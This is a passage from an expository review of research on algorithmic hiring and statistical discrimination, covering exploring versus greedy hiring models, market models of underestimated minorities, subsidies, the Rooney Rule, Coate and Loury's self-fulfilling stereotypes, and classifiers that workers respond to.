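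The bigger change was among other applicants, with the Asian share rising from 43 to 63 percent and the white share falling from 33 to 23 percent. Most applicants were Asian, so an algorithm with data on race classed them as familiar. Without that data, their less common educational and work backgrounds earned them larger bonuses. Exploration thus favours applicants who look unusual in the available data, who do not necessarily belong to groups the firm has neglected.

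The researchers also tried a quota that required the supervised model to choose interviewees in roughly the same racial proportions as the applicants. The estimated hire rate fell to about 10 percent, compared with 27 percent for UCB. Li and colleagues suggest that the quota was too rigid because it applied to every 100 applicants, forcing the model to choose about one Black or Hispanic person each time, however strong that round's candidates were.

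This result is a poor guide to quotas in general. Black and Hispanic people made up about 19 percent of those selected under the quota. If the company had hired none of them and still hired 32 percent of the others, the overall hiring rate would have been about 26 percent. Most of the drop must therefore have another cause, possibly the need to fill quotas for every group within such small batches. A quota that applied over a whole year might lower the hiring rate far less.

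### The gap with and without retraining

The Black and Hispanic share fell from 9.4 percent under the recruiters to 4.2 percent under the model. This comparison can't establish whether a feedback loop amplified an old difference, because it doesn't include the same model without retraining.

The 2021 draft includes such a model, trained once on the 2016–2017 data and never updated. Only 2.1 percent of the applicants it selected were Black or Hispanic, compared with 4.8 percent for the version that retrained. (The published paper's figure of 4.2 percent comes from a slightly different version of the retrained model.) The whole fall therefore occurred without feedback, and in this simulation the feedback loop created by retraining partly reversed it.

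A real loop might behave differently, because the simulated one received little new information. Li and colleagues could add an outcome only if the model selected someone recruiters had also interviewed. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, only about 130 of the model's 2,275 selections would have had outcomes. The true number may have been higher, but the original training data contained 2,617 interviews, so new outcomes probably arrived too slowly to change the model much.

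This limitation also affects UCB. Li and colleagues give the example of UCB selecting 50 theatre majors, of whom recruiters had interviewed only five. Five outcomes reduce uncertainty much less than 50 would, so the bonus for theatre majors stays high and the algorithm keeps selecting them. In real use, the bonuses would shrink faster, and the Black and Hispanic share might not stay as high as 24.3 percent.

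The researchers report no sign that either algorithm learned anything during the 16 months. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those UCB selected for interviews did not trend downward. The researchers take this to mean that these applicants did well enough in interviews to keep the algorithm from lowering its estimates, but the shortage of new outcomes could also explain it.

Li and colleagues simulated outcomes for every applicant to see how the algorithms would respond to more information. In one simulation, the hire rate for Black applicants rose steadily through 2018 until the company would have hired all of them. UCB soon responded and eventually selected almost only Black applicants. The supervised model adapted much more slowly because it had begun by selecting so few of them. In the 2021 draft, it adapted much faster when the hire rate rose for Asian or white applicants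 instead.

So in this simulation the supervised model was slow to correct itself but didn't lock in the old pattern permanently. The test was easy, though, because few real groups go from a hire rate of perhaps 10 percent to 100 percent in a year. The model might have taken much longer to adjust to a smaller improvement.

### When the outcome is the firm's own decision

Exploration can make up for a shortage of evidence but not for biased evidence. The algorithms predict whether the company would hire someone, and the company's interviewers make that decision. Suppose two groups would do the job equally well, but interviewers approve 40 percent of one and 20 percent of the other. UCB would interview more people from the second group, measure the 20 percent more precisely, and eventually select fewer people from that group. The filter for police records has the same weakness.

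Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe their results as a test of whether algorithms can improve the firm's decisions by its own standards. They had performance data for only about 200 employees. In this group, the recruiters' favourites were less likely to receive top ratings. People with high UCB scores were more likely to be promoted but not detectably more likely to get top ratings. The supervised model's scores had no clear relationship with either measure. Managers decide ratings and promotions too, so these measures may carry the same bias. The group also excludes everyone the company turned down.

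Counting only accepted offers as successes creates a separate distortion, because a strong candidate who takes a job elsewhere counts as a failure. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained the algorithms to predict offers instead. Black and Hispanic applicants made up less than 2 percent of the supervised model's selections and about 15 percent of UCB's.

### What exploration costs

At the estimated hire rates, the company would need about 370 interviews to make 100 hires with UCB, about 313 with the supervised model and 1,000 with its recruiters. Exploration therefore adds nearly 60 interviews for every 100 hires, but UCB would still require far fewer than the company's existing practice.

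The exploring algorithm's lower hire rate may also be temporary. By the end of the period, the two algorithms had nearly identical estimated hire rates, mainly because the supervised model's had declined. But the estimates over time are too noisy to establish a difference between the algorithms at any point. In theory, the information gained from exploration eventually leads to better choices. Li and colleagues note that this benefit may be small if a firm already has plenty of data and its applicants aren't changing. In their study, the benefit was clear only in the simulations with invented outcomes. A firm that explores also pays for all the extra interviews itself, even if other employers later benefit from what it learns.

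UCB's bonuses would also hurt some applicants. The number of interviews was fixed, so every person UCB selected because of a bonus displaced someone with a higher predicted chance of success. Compared with the supervised model, UCB would have moved about 460 interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, roughly 290 of them from Asian applicants and 160 from white ones. The people who lost those interviews would not benefit from the better information the company gained later. The supervised model also hurts some applicants, but they are capable people from groups it rarely selects, and the company would have no record of how well they might have done.

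## A market of employers that learns too little about a minority

If employers can learn from one another's hires, each would rather leave the exploration to others. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020, revised 2021) analyzes a market in which all employers behave this way. It focuses on statistical discrimination, in which employers treat groups differently because they use group membership to predict something they can't observe, not because they dislike anyone.

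### An unlucky first sample

Suppose employers have hired 1,000 people from a majority group, half of whom did well, and only five from a minority. The true chance of success is 50 percent in both groups. The five minority hires can turn out in 32 equally likely ways, of which one contains no success and five contain exactly one. So there is a 6 in 32 chance, about 19 percent, that the minority's observed success rate is 20 percent or less.

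If every firm hires from the group with the higher average, they will all now choose the majority. Its average would have to fall below 20 percent before anyone hired from the minority again, which is practically impossible with 1,000 results behind it. (Two successes out of five would also put the minority behind, so the risk of exclusion is really at least 50 percent.)

Good luck doesn't last in the same way, because firms then switch to hiring from the minority and the new results bring its average back towards 50 percent.

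### One hire per firm

In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms hire one after another. Each firm sees a fixed number of candidates from each group, hires one of them and leaves the market, so it gains nothing from what its hire teaches later firms. It knows the characteristics of all past candidates, whom earlier firms hired and how those workers performed. A worker's skill is

y = x·θ_g + ε

Here x is the candidate's recorded characteristics (such as exam scores), θ_g is the set of weights that turns these characteristics into skill for group g, and ε is the part of skill that nobody can predict. Each firm estimates the weights with a separate regression for each group and hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill.

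The true weights are the same for both groups, but the firms don't know that. Komiyama and Noda defend the separate regressions by arguing that the same document can mean different things for different people. They cite research finding that recommendation letters for women applying to medical faculties differed systematically from letters for men. A firm that knows this should read the two groups' letters differently, but then it can learn to read the minority's letters only from minority hires.

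Komiyama and Noda measure the harm by regret, which here means the skill that the market loses compared with firms that know the true weights:

Regret(N) = Σ (q_best − q_hired)

The sum covers all N firms after a short initial phase in which the model sets which group each firm hires from. A candidate's q is x·θ_g, the skill a fully informed firm would predict. Regret grows more slowly than N if firms learn to choose well, because the loss per firm shrinks, but it grows in proportion to N if they keep overlooking good minority candidates.

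With one candidate from each group per round, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, N. A market with 100 times as many firms has about ten times the regret, so the average loss per firm is about a tenth as large. With one minority candidate and more than log₂N majority candidates per round, there is a substantial chance that no firm hires from the minority after the initial phase, which Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation. Expected regret then grows roughly in proportion to N. As few as ten majority candidates per round exceed the log₂N threshold in a market of 1,000 firms, and 20 exceed it in a market of a million.

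### Why group size matters

An underestimated group can recover because candidates vary. Suppose early failures have left the minority's estimated weight at zero, so that firms predict zero skill for every minority candidate. Firms will then hire one of them only if they predict a skill below zero for every majority candidate in that round. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, each candidate has a single characteristic with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so about one person in 15 falls below zero.

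With one majority candidate per round, a firm would therefore hire from the minority about once in 15 rounds, and later firms would learn from the result. With two majority candidates, it would happen about once in 224 rounds, and with ten, less than once in 500 billion.

The result depends on how much candidates vary as well as on how many there are. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 2, even a single majority candidate would fall below zero only about once in 740 rounds.

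The logarithm in the theorem comes from a similar calculation. If each majority candidate has an even chance of being above average, all ten are below average in one round out of 1,024. There is about a 38 percent chance that this never happens in 1,000 rounds, in which case a badly underestimated group may never get a chance to be hired.

"Perpetual" here means only until the last of the N hires. With the majority fixed at ten candidates, the theorem covers about 1,000 hires. In an endless market the minority would eventually get another chance, but the example shows that the wait could be very long.

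Komiyama and Noda also simulated 4,000 markets of 1,000 firms for each of several majority group sizes, always with two minority candidates per round. Perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates per round and became more common with 10, 30 and 100. The firms started with only two minority hires on record, so a misleading start was more likely than it would be for a group with even a modest hiring history.

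### When varied applicants are enough

Other researchers are more hopeful about learning without deliberate exploration. Computer scientists call a rule greedy if it always picks the option that currently looks best, as the firms in this market do. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that with two options, greedy learning can improve as fast as the best exploring methods if people are diverse enough.

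In a typical case, a doctor chooses between two treatments, and early results may make treatment B look worse on average. It will still look better for some patients with unusual records, and their results correct the estimate. The theorem requires that, whatever the current estimates are, each option looks best for a varied set of people. Without this condition, greedy learning succeeds only some of the time. Bastani and colleagues also cite a test on 524 public datasets in which a greedy method beat a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400.

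*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) requires less variety. It lets an adversary choose the most unhelpful characteristics possible, then adds a little random noise. If the same weights apply to every option, greedy learning needs no early data, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If each option has its own weights, greedy learning needs some early observations of every option, called a "warm start". The number needed doesn't depend on how many rounds follow, but it rises as the noise gets smaller. Without a warm start, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even in simple cases. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that greedy learning nearly matches the best possible algorithm when the data are diverse.

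Komiyama and Noda's applicants are diverse too, so diversity alone can't explain the disagreement. The hopeful results assume that an underestimated option will still look best often enough to produce new evidence. That is plausible for treatment B, because its only rival is treatment A, which will seem to suit some patients badly. It is less plausible for a minority applicant, who has to beat the best of many majority applicants, because the best of even ten applicants is seldom poor. A large enough warm start also solves the problem, because firms then don't underestimate the minority so badly.

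If firms fitted one regression to everybody, they could learn about the minority from majority hires. But if an exam score or a letter means something different for minority applicants, this regression would misjudge them, and the few minority hires would have little influence on it.

The kind of evidence employers see can also matter. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which employers learn about individual workers on the job. If employers learn mainly from successes, early discrimination corrects itself, because an employer gradually loses confidence in a favoured worker who achieves nothing notable and tries someone else. If they learn mainly from failures, a favoured worker who avoids mistakes looks better and better, and the employer has no reason to try anyone else.

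An organisation may not know in advance whether its applicants are varied enough. For such cases, Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, a method that starts out greedy, keeps testing whether any option is getting too little varied data, and explores only if the test detects a problem.

### Paying firms to take a chance

A single organisation could adopt Greedy-First for its own benefit, but each firm in Komiyama and Noda's market hires only once and so has no reason to explore. The researchers therefore propose that the government pay firms to explore. The subsidy for hiring a candidate is the difference between an optimistic estimate and the best estimate of the candidate's skill, much like the bonus in the exploring algorithm that Li and colleagues tested.

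Suppose a firm predicts a skill of 50 for a majority candidate and 40 for a minority candidate. Because there is so little data on the minority, the minority candidate's skill could plausibly be as high as 55, while the majority candidate's could be no higher than 51. The subsidy is then 15 for the minority candidate and 1 for the majority candidate, so the firm does better by hiring the minority candidate.

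With this subsidy, regret grows roughly with the square root of N even when the groups are unequal in size, and the total cost of the subsidy grows no faster than that. Individual payments shrink as data accumulate, but they never stop, because some uncertainty always remains.

Komiyama and Noda's hybrid subsidy ends once the uncertainty about a candidate falls below a threshold that depends on how much candidates ordinarily differ. After that, those differences are enough to get some minority candidates hired, even if firms still slightly underestimate the group. Regret again grows roughly with the square root of N, but the total subsidy hardly rises as the market grows. In simulations with ten majority and two minority candidates per round, the hybrid subsidy cost much less than the permanent one and produced less regret, probably because the permanent subsidy led firms to explore too much.

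Komiyama and Noda set the threshold's adjustable part, a, to 1. Halving it would keep the subsidy going for longer, lowering one factor in their limit on regret from 1.28 to 1.06 but raising the matching factor for the subsidy from 2.1 to 4.8. To calculate the payments, a government would need the whole market's hiring and performance records and would have to know how firms make their predictions. Regret doesn't include the cost to taxpayers.

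### A guaranteed interview

The Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate, is easier to administer. The US National Football League introduced it for senior coaching and management jobs, and companies including Amazon and Facebook later adopted versions of it.

To study the rule, Komiyama and Noda add an interview stage to their model. A firm invites two finalists, learns something new about each and hires one. Without the rule, firms that underestimate the minority may invite only majority candidates and so never learn that they are wrong. With the rule, a minority finalist who interviews very well can overcome a low prediction, and the firm's experience with that person then improves later predictions. This works well only if interviews reveal a lot. If they add little to the application, firms will almost never hire the minority finalist.

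The rule can be unfair to majority candidates. With ten majority and two minority candidates, all equally likely to be the best, the top two both come from the majority in 68 percent of rounds. The rule then denies the second-best candidate an interview. This would happen even if firms had learned to judge both groups perfectly, so the losses keep recurring and regret grows in proportion to N.

In the simulations, a permanent Rooney Rule produced more regret than no intervention. Dropping the rule after 100 of the 1,000 rounds reduced regret and made hiring fairer. These comparisons assume that recruiters have no prejudice. Komiyama and Noda cite a 2018 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which the rule can improve an employer's hires if its recruiters are unconsciously biased.

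### If old hiring data go out of date

Temporary measures work in this model because data remain useful forever. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, assume instead that a firm's ability to judge a group depends on how many of its members the firm hired recently. The group's hiring rate then settles at a particular positive level if the firm's initial ability to judge its members was above a threshold, and at zero otherwise. If a firm is initially slightly better at judging one of two equally skilled groups, it can therefore end up hiring only from that group. The threshold is higher for smaller groups, and their hiring rate is lower even when the firm starts above it.

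Which remedies work depends on whether hiring data lose their value over time. In Komiyama and Noda's model, hiring 100 people at once gives employers about as much information as hiring one person in each of 100 rounds. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, hiring them all at once may lift a group above the threshold permanently, while hiring them one at a time may have no lasting effect. Neither paper measures how quickly real hiring data lose their value. But jobs change and staff leave, so a subsidy that ends as soon as the records look large enough might end too early.

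### Managers who learn from their own hires

Some field evidence, from human managers and not algorithms, shows that a few bad hires can make employers less willing to hire from a group. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) studies a large American retailer where department managers choose new staff from the personnel office's shortlists. The data cover 7,615 new managers and the 138,323 Black and white workers they hired between 2009 and 2016. A hire counted as a bad experience if the worker quit or lost the job within three months, which happened about as often with Black workers (21 percent) as with white workers (19 percent).

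When a manager's first Black hires went badly, the Black share of the manager's hires fell by about 14 percent over the next three rounds of hiring and by about 5 percent over the three after that. Bad first experiences with white workers had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Benson and Lepage estimate that managers' first experiences reduced later Black hiring by 7.3 percent overall, or about 1,000 hires a year. This estimate is uncertain because up to a tenth of their calculations on resampled data showed no reduction.

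After a bad experience, a manager's next Black hires were less likely to leave early, which suggests that the manager had started to demand more of Black applicants. This is evidence against prejudice as the explanation for the pattern. A prejudiced manager could both drive Black workers out and avoid hiring more, but would keep having bad experiences.

In areas where Black people were a smaller share of the population, Black hiring fell by 46 percent over the three rounds after a bad start, compared with 13 percent elsewhere, although the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.097).

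The managers' reaction also faded. One round after a first bad experience, managers were 15 percentage points less likely than other managers to have hired another Black worker. After 12 rounds, or about two and a half years, the gap was 5 points. This looks more like slow correction than perpetual underestimation. A third of the hires in the data were Black, so most managers probably kept seeing strong Black candidates.

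The retailer's records can't show what managers would have believed if they had been unable to avoid Black applicants. Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, tested the link between avoiding a group and beliefs about it in an online experiment. Participants acted as employers for 15 rounds and earned money for puzzles their workers solved. In the main version, 297 employers chose each round whether to hire from a majority group of 150 workers or a minority group of 50. Another 135 employers had to hire from the minority group every round.

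Lepage's *Online Appendix for “Experience-based Discrimination”* reports that a bad first hire lowered employers' final estimate of the minority's average by 0.4 puzzles more when they were free to avoid the group. Part of the bad impression therefore lasted because employers stopped collecting evidence. Employers who were free to choose also made about 0.6 fewer minority hires after a bad first one, compared with an average of about five. A bonus worth two solved puzzles for each minority hire removed this effect, which gives some support for subsidies. Lepage ran the versions of the experiment at different times, so these comparisons are slightly weaker evidence than a fully randomised experiment would provide.

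The retailer's managers seemed to ignore the experiences of other managers in the same store. Benson and Lepage suggest pooling this information, for example in a hiring algorithm. The chance that all the first Black hires leave early is 20 to 25 percent for a single manager, but below 1 percent for all four or five managers in a store. Pooling therefore makes a misleading start much less likely. However, when managers learn separately, those with good early experiences keep hiring from the group regardless of their colleagues' experiences, and pooling removes this safeguard. In Komiyama and Noda's market, every firm relies on the same data, so if those data are misleading, no employer is left to collect the evidence that would correct them.

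## Self-fulfilling stereotypes: workers who respond to the standard they expect

In Komiyama and Noda's market, employers underestimate a minority, and hiring more of its members would correct the error. But employers' low expectations of a group can also be accurate because of how they treat it. If they doubt that its members are qualified, they promote few of them, and training for the better jobs is no longer worthwhile. Fewer members then train, and the employers' doubts prove correct, even if the group started out as able as any other.

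### Noisy signals and self-confirming beliefs

Economists usually trace the theory of statistical discrimination to articles by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, point out that Phelps and Arrow explain inequality differently.

In Phelps's account, employers see a score that measures a worker's skill with some error. The best estimate of the worker's skill lies between the score and the average for the worker's group:

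estimate = k × score + (1 − k) × group average

The weight k equals σ²/(σ² + σₑ²), where σ² is the variance of skill within the group and σₑ² is the variance of the error, so a noisier score gets less weight.

Suppose skill averages 50 in two groups, with a standard deviation of 10. The error in the test score has a standard deviation of 5 for the majority and 10 for the minority, perhaps because of a language barrier. Then k, the weight on the score, is 0.8 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. With a score of 70, a majority worker's skill is estimated at 66 and a minority worker's at 60. With a score of 30, the estimates are 34 and 40. Strong minority workers therefore tend to earn less than equally skilled majority workers, and weak ones tend to earn more, while the average wage is the same in both groups.

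The noise does more damage when good jobs are scarce. If employers require an estimate of at least 65, about 4.7 percent of the majority qualify, compared with 1.7 percent of the minority. The noise can also discourage training, because it hides part of any improvement. In a 1983 extension by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, workers train in proportion to k, so the minority in this example would train five-eighths as much as the majority.

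Phelps's account requires some initial difference between the groups, either in average skill or in how well employers can measure it, but Arrow's does not. In Arrow's account, employers' beliefs about a group affect whether its members acquire skills, and more than one belief can turn out to be correct. Neither theory predicts which group employers will distrust. Fang and Moro note that these models are better at explaining why inequality persists than how it began, and that the models mostly leave its origins to be explained by history.

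### The employer's standard and the worker's decision

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) turned Arrow's idea into the standard model. In Arrow's version, minority workers earn less for the same work. Coate and Loury assume equal pay for the same job, since the law requires it and violations are fairly easy to detect, but let the chance of promotion differ between groups.

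Each worker first decides whether to train, which is more burdensome for some than for others. Only those who train are qualified for the better job. The employer then decides whom to promote, knowing each worker's group and test result but not whether the worker trained. The employer gains from promoting a qualified worker and loses from promoting an unqualified one. Workers want the promotion whether or not they are qualified.

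Let π be the share of a group that the employer believes is qualified. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a worker with test result s is qualified is

P = π f(s) / [π f(s) + (1 − π) g(s)]

where f(s) is the chance that a qualified worker gets that result and g(s) is the chance that an unqualified one does. The employer promotes the worker if P × gain is at least (1 − P) × loss. A higher π raises P for every ambiguous result, so employers set an easier standard for groups they think well of.

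Workers know what standard to expect. The benefit of training is

w × (chance of promotion if qualified − chance of promotion if unqualified)

where w is the value of the better job. A worker trains if this benefit is at least as large as the cost. Very strict and very lenient standards both remove the incentive, because training makes no difference if employers promote nobody or everybody.

Employers' belief about the share of a group that trains is self-confirming if the standard they set in response leads exactly that share to train. When several beliefs are self-confirming, employers can end up with different beliefs about identical groups.

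### Identical groups at 50 and 20 percent

Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test that has three results. In a variation on their example, qualified workers clearly pass 40 percent of the time and otherwise get an ambiguous result. Unqualified workers get an ambiguous result 30 percent of the time and otherwise fail. The employer's gain and loss are both 1, the better job is also worth 1, and training costs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.2 in both groups.

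A clear pass proves that a worker is qualified, and a clear failure proves the opposite. The employer's belief π matters only for ambiguous results, where the probability that the worker is qualified is 0.6π/[0.6π + 0.3(1 − π)]. Promotion becomes worthwhile when this probability reaches one half, which happens when π is one third.

If employers believe that more than a third of a group is qualified, they promote its ambiguous workers. Qualified members are then certain to be promoted, and unqualified members have a 30 percent chance. Training is therefore worth 0.7, so the 50 percent of the group whose training costs are between 0.2 and 0.7 choose to train.

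If employers believe that less than a third of a group is qualified, they promote only the members who pass clearly. Qualified members then have a 40 percent chance of promotion and unqualified members have none, so training is worth 0.4. Only 20 percent of the group trains.

Both beliefs are correct once workers have responded. Employers promote 65 percent of the trusted group and 8 percent of the distrusted one, even though the groups started out identical. The outcome depends entirely on the employers' starting belief. If they guess that 35 percent of a group is qualified, they will find that 50 percent is, and if they guess 30 percent, they will find that 20 percent is.

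The low outcome is bad for employers too, because they earn 35 per 100 workers from the trusted group and only 8 per 100 from the other. But one employer can't fix this alone. Among 100 distrusted workers, 36 have ambiguous results and only 12 of those are qualified, so an employer who promoted all 36 would lose 12 on them. Promoting them also wouldn't lead more people to train, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. Onuchic classifies Arrow's kind of discrimination as an inefficient failure to coordinate, which undercuts any defence of it as a sensible use of information.

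### Why more data doesn't help

More records would not correct the employer's belief, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the distrusted group's 20 percent qualification rate. Promoting ambiguous workers to learn about them would not correct it either, because the employer would find that a third were qualified, as expected. In the terminology of performative prediction, the belief is stable.

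People can mistake the cause of the gap even when the data are accurate. Coate and Loury warn that employers or outside observers may attribute the gap to some limitation of the group when the employers' own standard produces it. To find out which is the cause, someone would have to change the standard for the whole group and wait for new workers to respond. A large employer could do this if its staff train with its own promotions in mind.

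Better information about individuals helps more. If qualified workers got a clear pass 60 percent of the time instead of 40, training would be worth 0.6 even to people who expected the strict standard, and 40 percent of the distrusted group would train.

### A rule of equal promotion rates

The simplest remedy would be to require the same standard for everyone. If the trusted group is three-quarters of the workforce, employers who ignored group membership would believe that 42.5 percent of all workers were qualified. They would promote ambiguous workers from both groups, and 50 percent of each would train. (If the distrusted group made up more than five-ninths of the workforce, the combined figure would be below a third, and both groups would sink to 20 percent.)

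Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator can rarely see everything an employer knew about each worker. They study a rule that is easier to enforce, which requires employers to promote the same percentage of each group.

In the example, employers must raise the minority's promotion rate or lower the majority's. An employer loses 1 by promoting a worker who clearly failed, but only a third, on average, by turning down an ambiguous majority worker, because two-thirds of such workers are qualified. But if the majority is three times as large, the employer has to turn down three times as many people to close the same gap. Once the majority is more than three-quarters of workers, employers lose less by promoting minority workers who failed.

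Suppose employers promote every minority worker with an ambiguous result and a fraction *a* of those who clearly fail. An unqualified minority worker's chance of promotion is then 0.3 + 0.7*a*. This lowers the value of training to 0.7(1 − *a*), so the share who train is 0.5 − 0.7*a*. If π is the share of the minority that is qualified, equal promotion rates require *a* to be (0.5 − π)/(1 − π). Two outcomes satisfy both conditions. In one, *a* is zero and half of each group is qualified. In the other, employers promote two-sevenths of the minority workers who clearly fail, and only 30 percent of the minority is qualified.

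| | Trusted group | Distrusted group, no rule | Distrusted group, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of promotion if qualified | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Chance of promotion if unqualified | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Share promoted | 65% | 8% | 65% |
| Employer's profit per 100 workers | 35 | 8 | −5 |

Coate and Loury call the unequal outcome "patronizing", because employers expect less of the group and so make success easier for its unqualified members. In this example, the rule also leads to that outcome. If employers start from a belief of 20 percent and update it each round, the share who train goes to 24, 26 and 27 percent and approaches 30. The equal outcome is less stable, since a belief of 49 percent would also drift down to 30.

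Here the rule raises the share of the group who train from 20 to 30 percent, which is still below the one-third cutoff. If the government repeals the rule, employers go back to the strict standard and the share falls back to 20 percent. In Coate and Loury's own version, where training costs run from 0 to 1, the rule can lower the share of the minority who are qualified. With 80 percent of the majority qualified, the minority ends up at 20 percent, even if 40 percent were qualified before the rule.

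While the patronising outcome lasts, minority workers get far more promotions than they would without the rule, and those who don't train are more likely to be promoted than untrained majority workers. But the outcome harms employers, as well as the group's skills and reputation. The example is therefore a stronger argument against expecting a temporary rule to have lasting effects than against using the rule to share out good jobs.

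Under other conditions, the rule leads to equality. In the version of Coate and Loury's model where the test has three possible results, the rule removes the stereotype if less than half of the majority is qualified. As a rough guide for the general model, they suggest that the rule works if the test is a weak indicator of who trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the strongest incentive. They also caution that the groups can become equal because employers come to think less of the majority, which would leave both groups worse off.

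### Does the rule discourage training in the laboratory?

*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's model on human participants. Their behaviour matched most features of the prediction where the model predicts equality, but diverged from it where the model predicts the patronising outcome. An earlier version of the paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributed the divergence to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. A qualified worker is sure of promotion under the affirmative action rule, and on this account that certainty led participants to train too much.

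A follow-up by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, added a stage after the rule ends. Ninety students at an Australian university played workers from the distrusted group, while a computer played the employers and the majority. In each round, participants saw a random training cost and decided whether to pay it. The instructions described this as an investment game and did not mention discrimination. There were 10 rounds without the rule, 15 with it and 10 after its removal. The table gives the share who trained in the last three rounds of each stage, with the theory's prediction in brackets.

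| Predicted result of the rule | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 43% (10%) | 43% (40%) | 47% (40%) |
| Patronising, with some improvement | 31% (10%) | 27% (20%) | 28% (10%) |
| Patronising, with less training than before | 63% (40%) | 38% (20%) | 50% (40%) |

Participants trained more than predicted in every cell. The researchers suggest possible explanations, including optimism and a wish to please the experimenter. They still conclude that most changes were in the direction the theory predicts.

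That conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted the data. In the raw figures, the rule had no visible effect where it should have produced equality, and training fell slightly where it should have risen. The clearest support is in the last row, where training dropped by 25 points under the rule and recovered by 12 afterwards. But when they adjusted for training costs and a general decline over the rounds, that drop disappeared and the effects predicted in the first two rows appeared. So the experiment doesn't settle whether such a rule discourages training.

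The experiment also tests only how workers respond to employers' expectations. Before the rule took effect, the computerised employers' low expectations stayed fixed whatever participants did. Real employers who expected 10 percent of workers to be qualified and found that over 40 percent were might have dropped the stereotype without any rule. Feltovich and colleagues similarly suggest that overinvestment outside the laboratory could gradually weaken stereotypes.

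### Paying workers to succeed

Coate and Loury compare the rule with subsidies for promotion, paid either to workers or to employers. To pay these subsidies, the government needs to see only who was promoted, which is also all it needs to see to enforce equal rates. It can't easily subsidise training directly if training means, for example, studying hard at school.

Suppose the government pays a bonus of 0.4 to each distrusted worker who wins a promotion. The better job is now worth 1.4 to them. Even under the strict standard, training is worth 0.56, so 36 percent of the group trains. That is above one third, so employers start promoting ambiguous workers, which raises the value of training to 0.98 and the share who train to 78 percent. When the government ends the bonus, the share falls to 50 percent and stays there, because employers have no reason to return to the strict standard.

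The bonus has to be big enough to change the employers' standard. With a bonus of 0.3, only 32 percent would train, employers would keep their standard, and the gain would disappear when the payments stopped. The bonus is also expensive at its peak, when about 85 percent of the group would be receiving it.

Paying employers is riskier because here it also affects workers' incentive to train. It worked in Komiyama and Noda's model, where workers' skills were fixed. In the example, a subsidy of 0.4 per promotion would lead employers to promote ambiguous workers, and the group would reach 50 percent. A subsidy above 1 would make it profitable to promote even those who clearly failed, and nobody would train. In some cases of Coate and Loury's general model, no employer subsidy removes the stereotype.

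They conclude that bonuses for workers are usually the better way to dispel a stereotype. The exception is when employers promote nobody from a group. A larger bonus is then useless, because members of the group have no chance of winning it, and forcing employers to promote some of them may be the only way to start changing the stereotype.

### When the employer is a trained classifier

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) replaces the employer with a model that an institution retrains each round to maximise its profit. People choose to become qualified if the current model rewards qualified members of their group sufficiently more often than unqualified ones. The model usually has to apply the same rule to everyone.

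One rule for everybody would remove the Coate and Loury stereotype if test results meant the same thing in both groups, as the combined 42.5 percent did in the example. Such a rule is also easier to enforce on software than on a manager, because an auditor can check what information a program uses. But Liu and colleagues assume that qualified people from different groups look different on paper, as recommendation letters for men and women can differ.

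In a numerical example based on their framework, qualified members of group 1 score above 50 on a test and unqualified ones score below 50. For group 2, the dividing line is 70. The groups are equally large, scores are spread evenly on either side of the line, the job is worth 0.5, costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the employer's gain and loss are equal.

With a cutoff of 50, the test judges group 1 perfectly, and 50 percent of its members train. Some unqualified members of group 2 get the job, so group 2 gains less from training, and only 36 percent of its members train. With a cutoff of 70, 50 percent of group 2 trains, but qualified members of group 1 often miss out, and only 30 percent of group 1 trains. Retraining the model doesn't change either cutoff, so which group does well depends on which one the employer happens to use first. Liu and colleagues find a more balanced cutoff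 between the two, but it is unstable.

In another version, the two groups are mirror images. If the employer gains more from a qualified recruit than it loses from an unqualified one, retraining favours whichever group is currently more qualified, and any initial difference grows until one group has a perfect rule and the other a poor one. If the loss is larger, the model favours the less qualified group. That group then trains more, the model switches to favouring the other group, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

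Both problems disappear if a single rule can judge everyone perfectly. Retraining then leads every group to the highest achievable share of qualified members. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a single group when the rule is nearly perfect. Separate rules for each group also work if each judges its group perfectly. But if the rules are imperfect, a group with its own rule can get stuck in its own version of the 20 percent outcome, when a shared rule might have encouraged more of its members to become qualified.

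Liu and colleagues ran illustrative simulations with the score distributions from 301,536 American credit records, treating ability to repay as something people choose to acquire. Using a separate rule for each group raised the share of white and Asian people who qualified and lowered the share of Black and Hispanic people who did, in each case by less than three percentage points. When they assumed other distributions of costs, the effects were large and depended on where each group started.

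Lowering the average cost for Black applicants raised the share who qualified, but large reductions lowered the shares in other groups. Below a certain cost, the share of Black applicants who qualified also fell, because retraining with a separate rule began to cycle. Liu and colleagues stress that these simulations are not policy advice. The model also assumes unlimited data and full knowledge of who is qualified, including people the employer rejected, so it leaves out selective labels.

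### Ratings that become more accurate with attention

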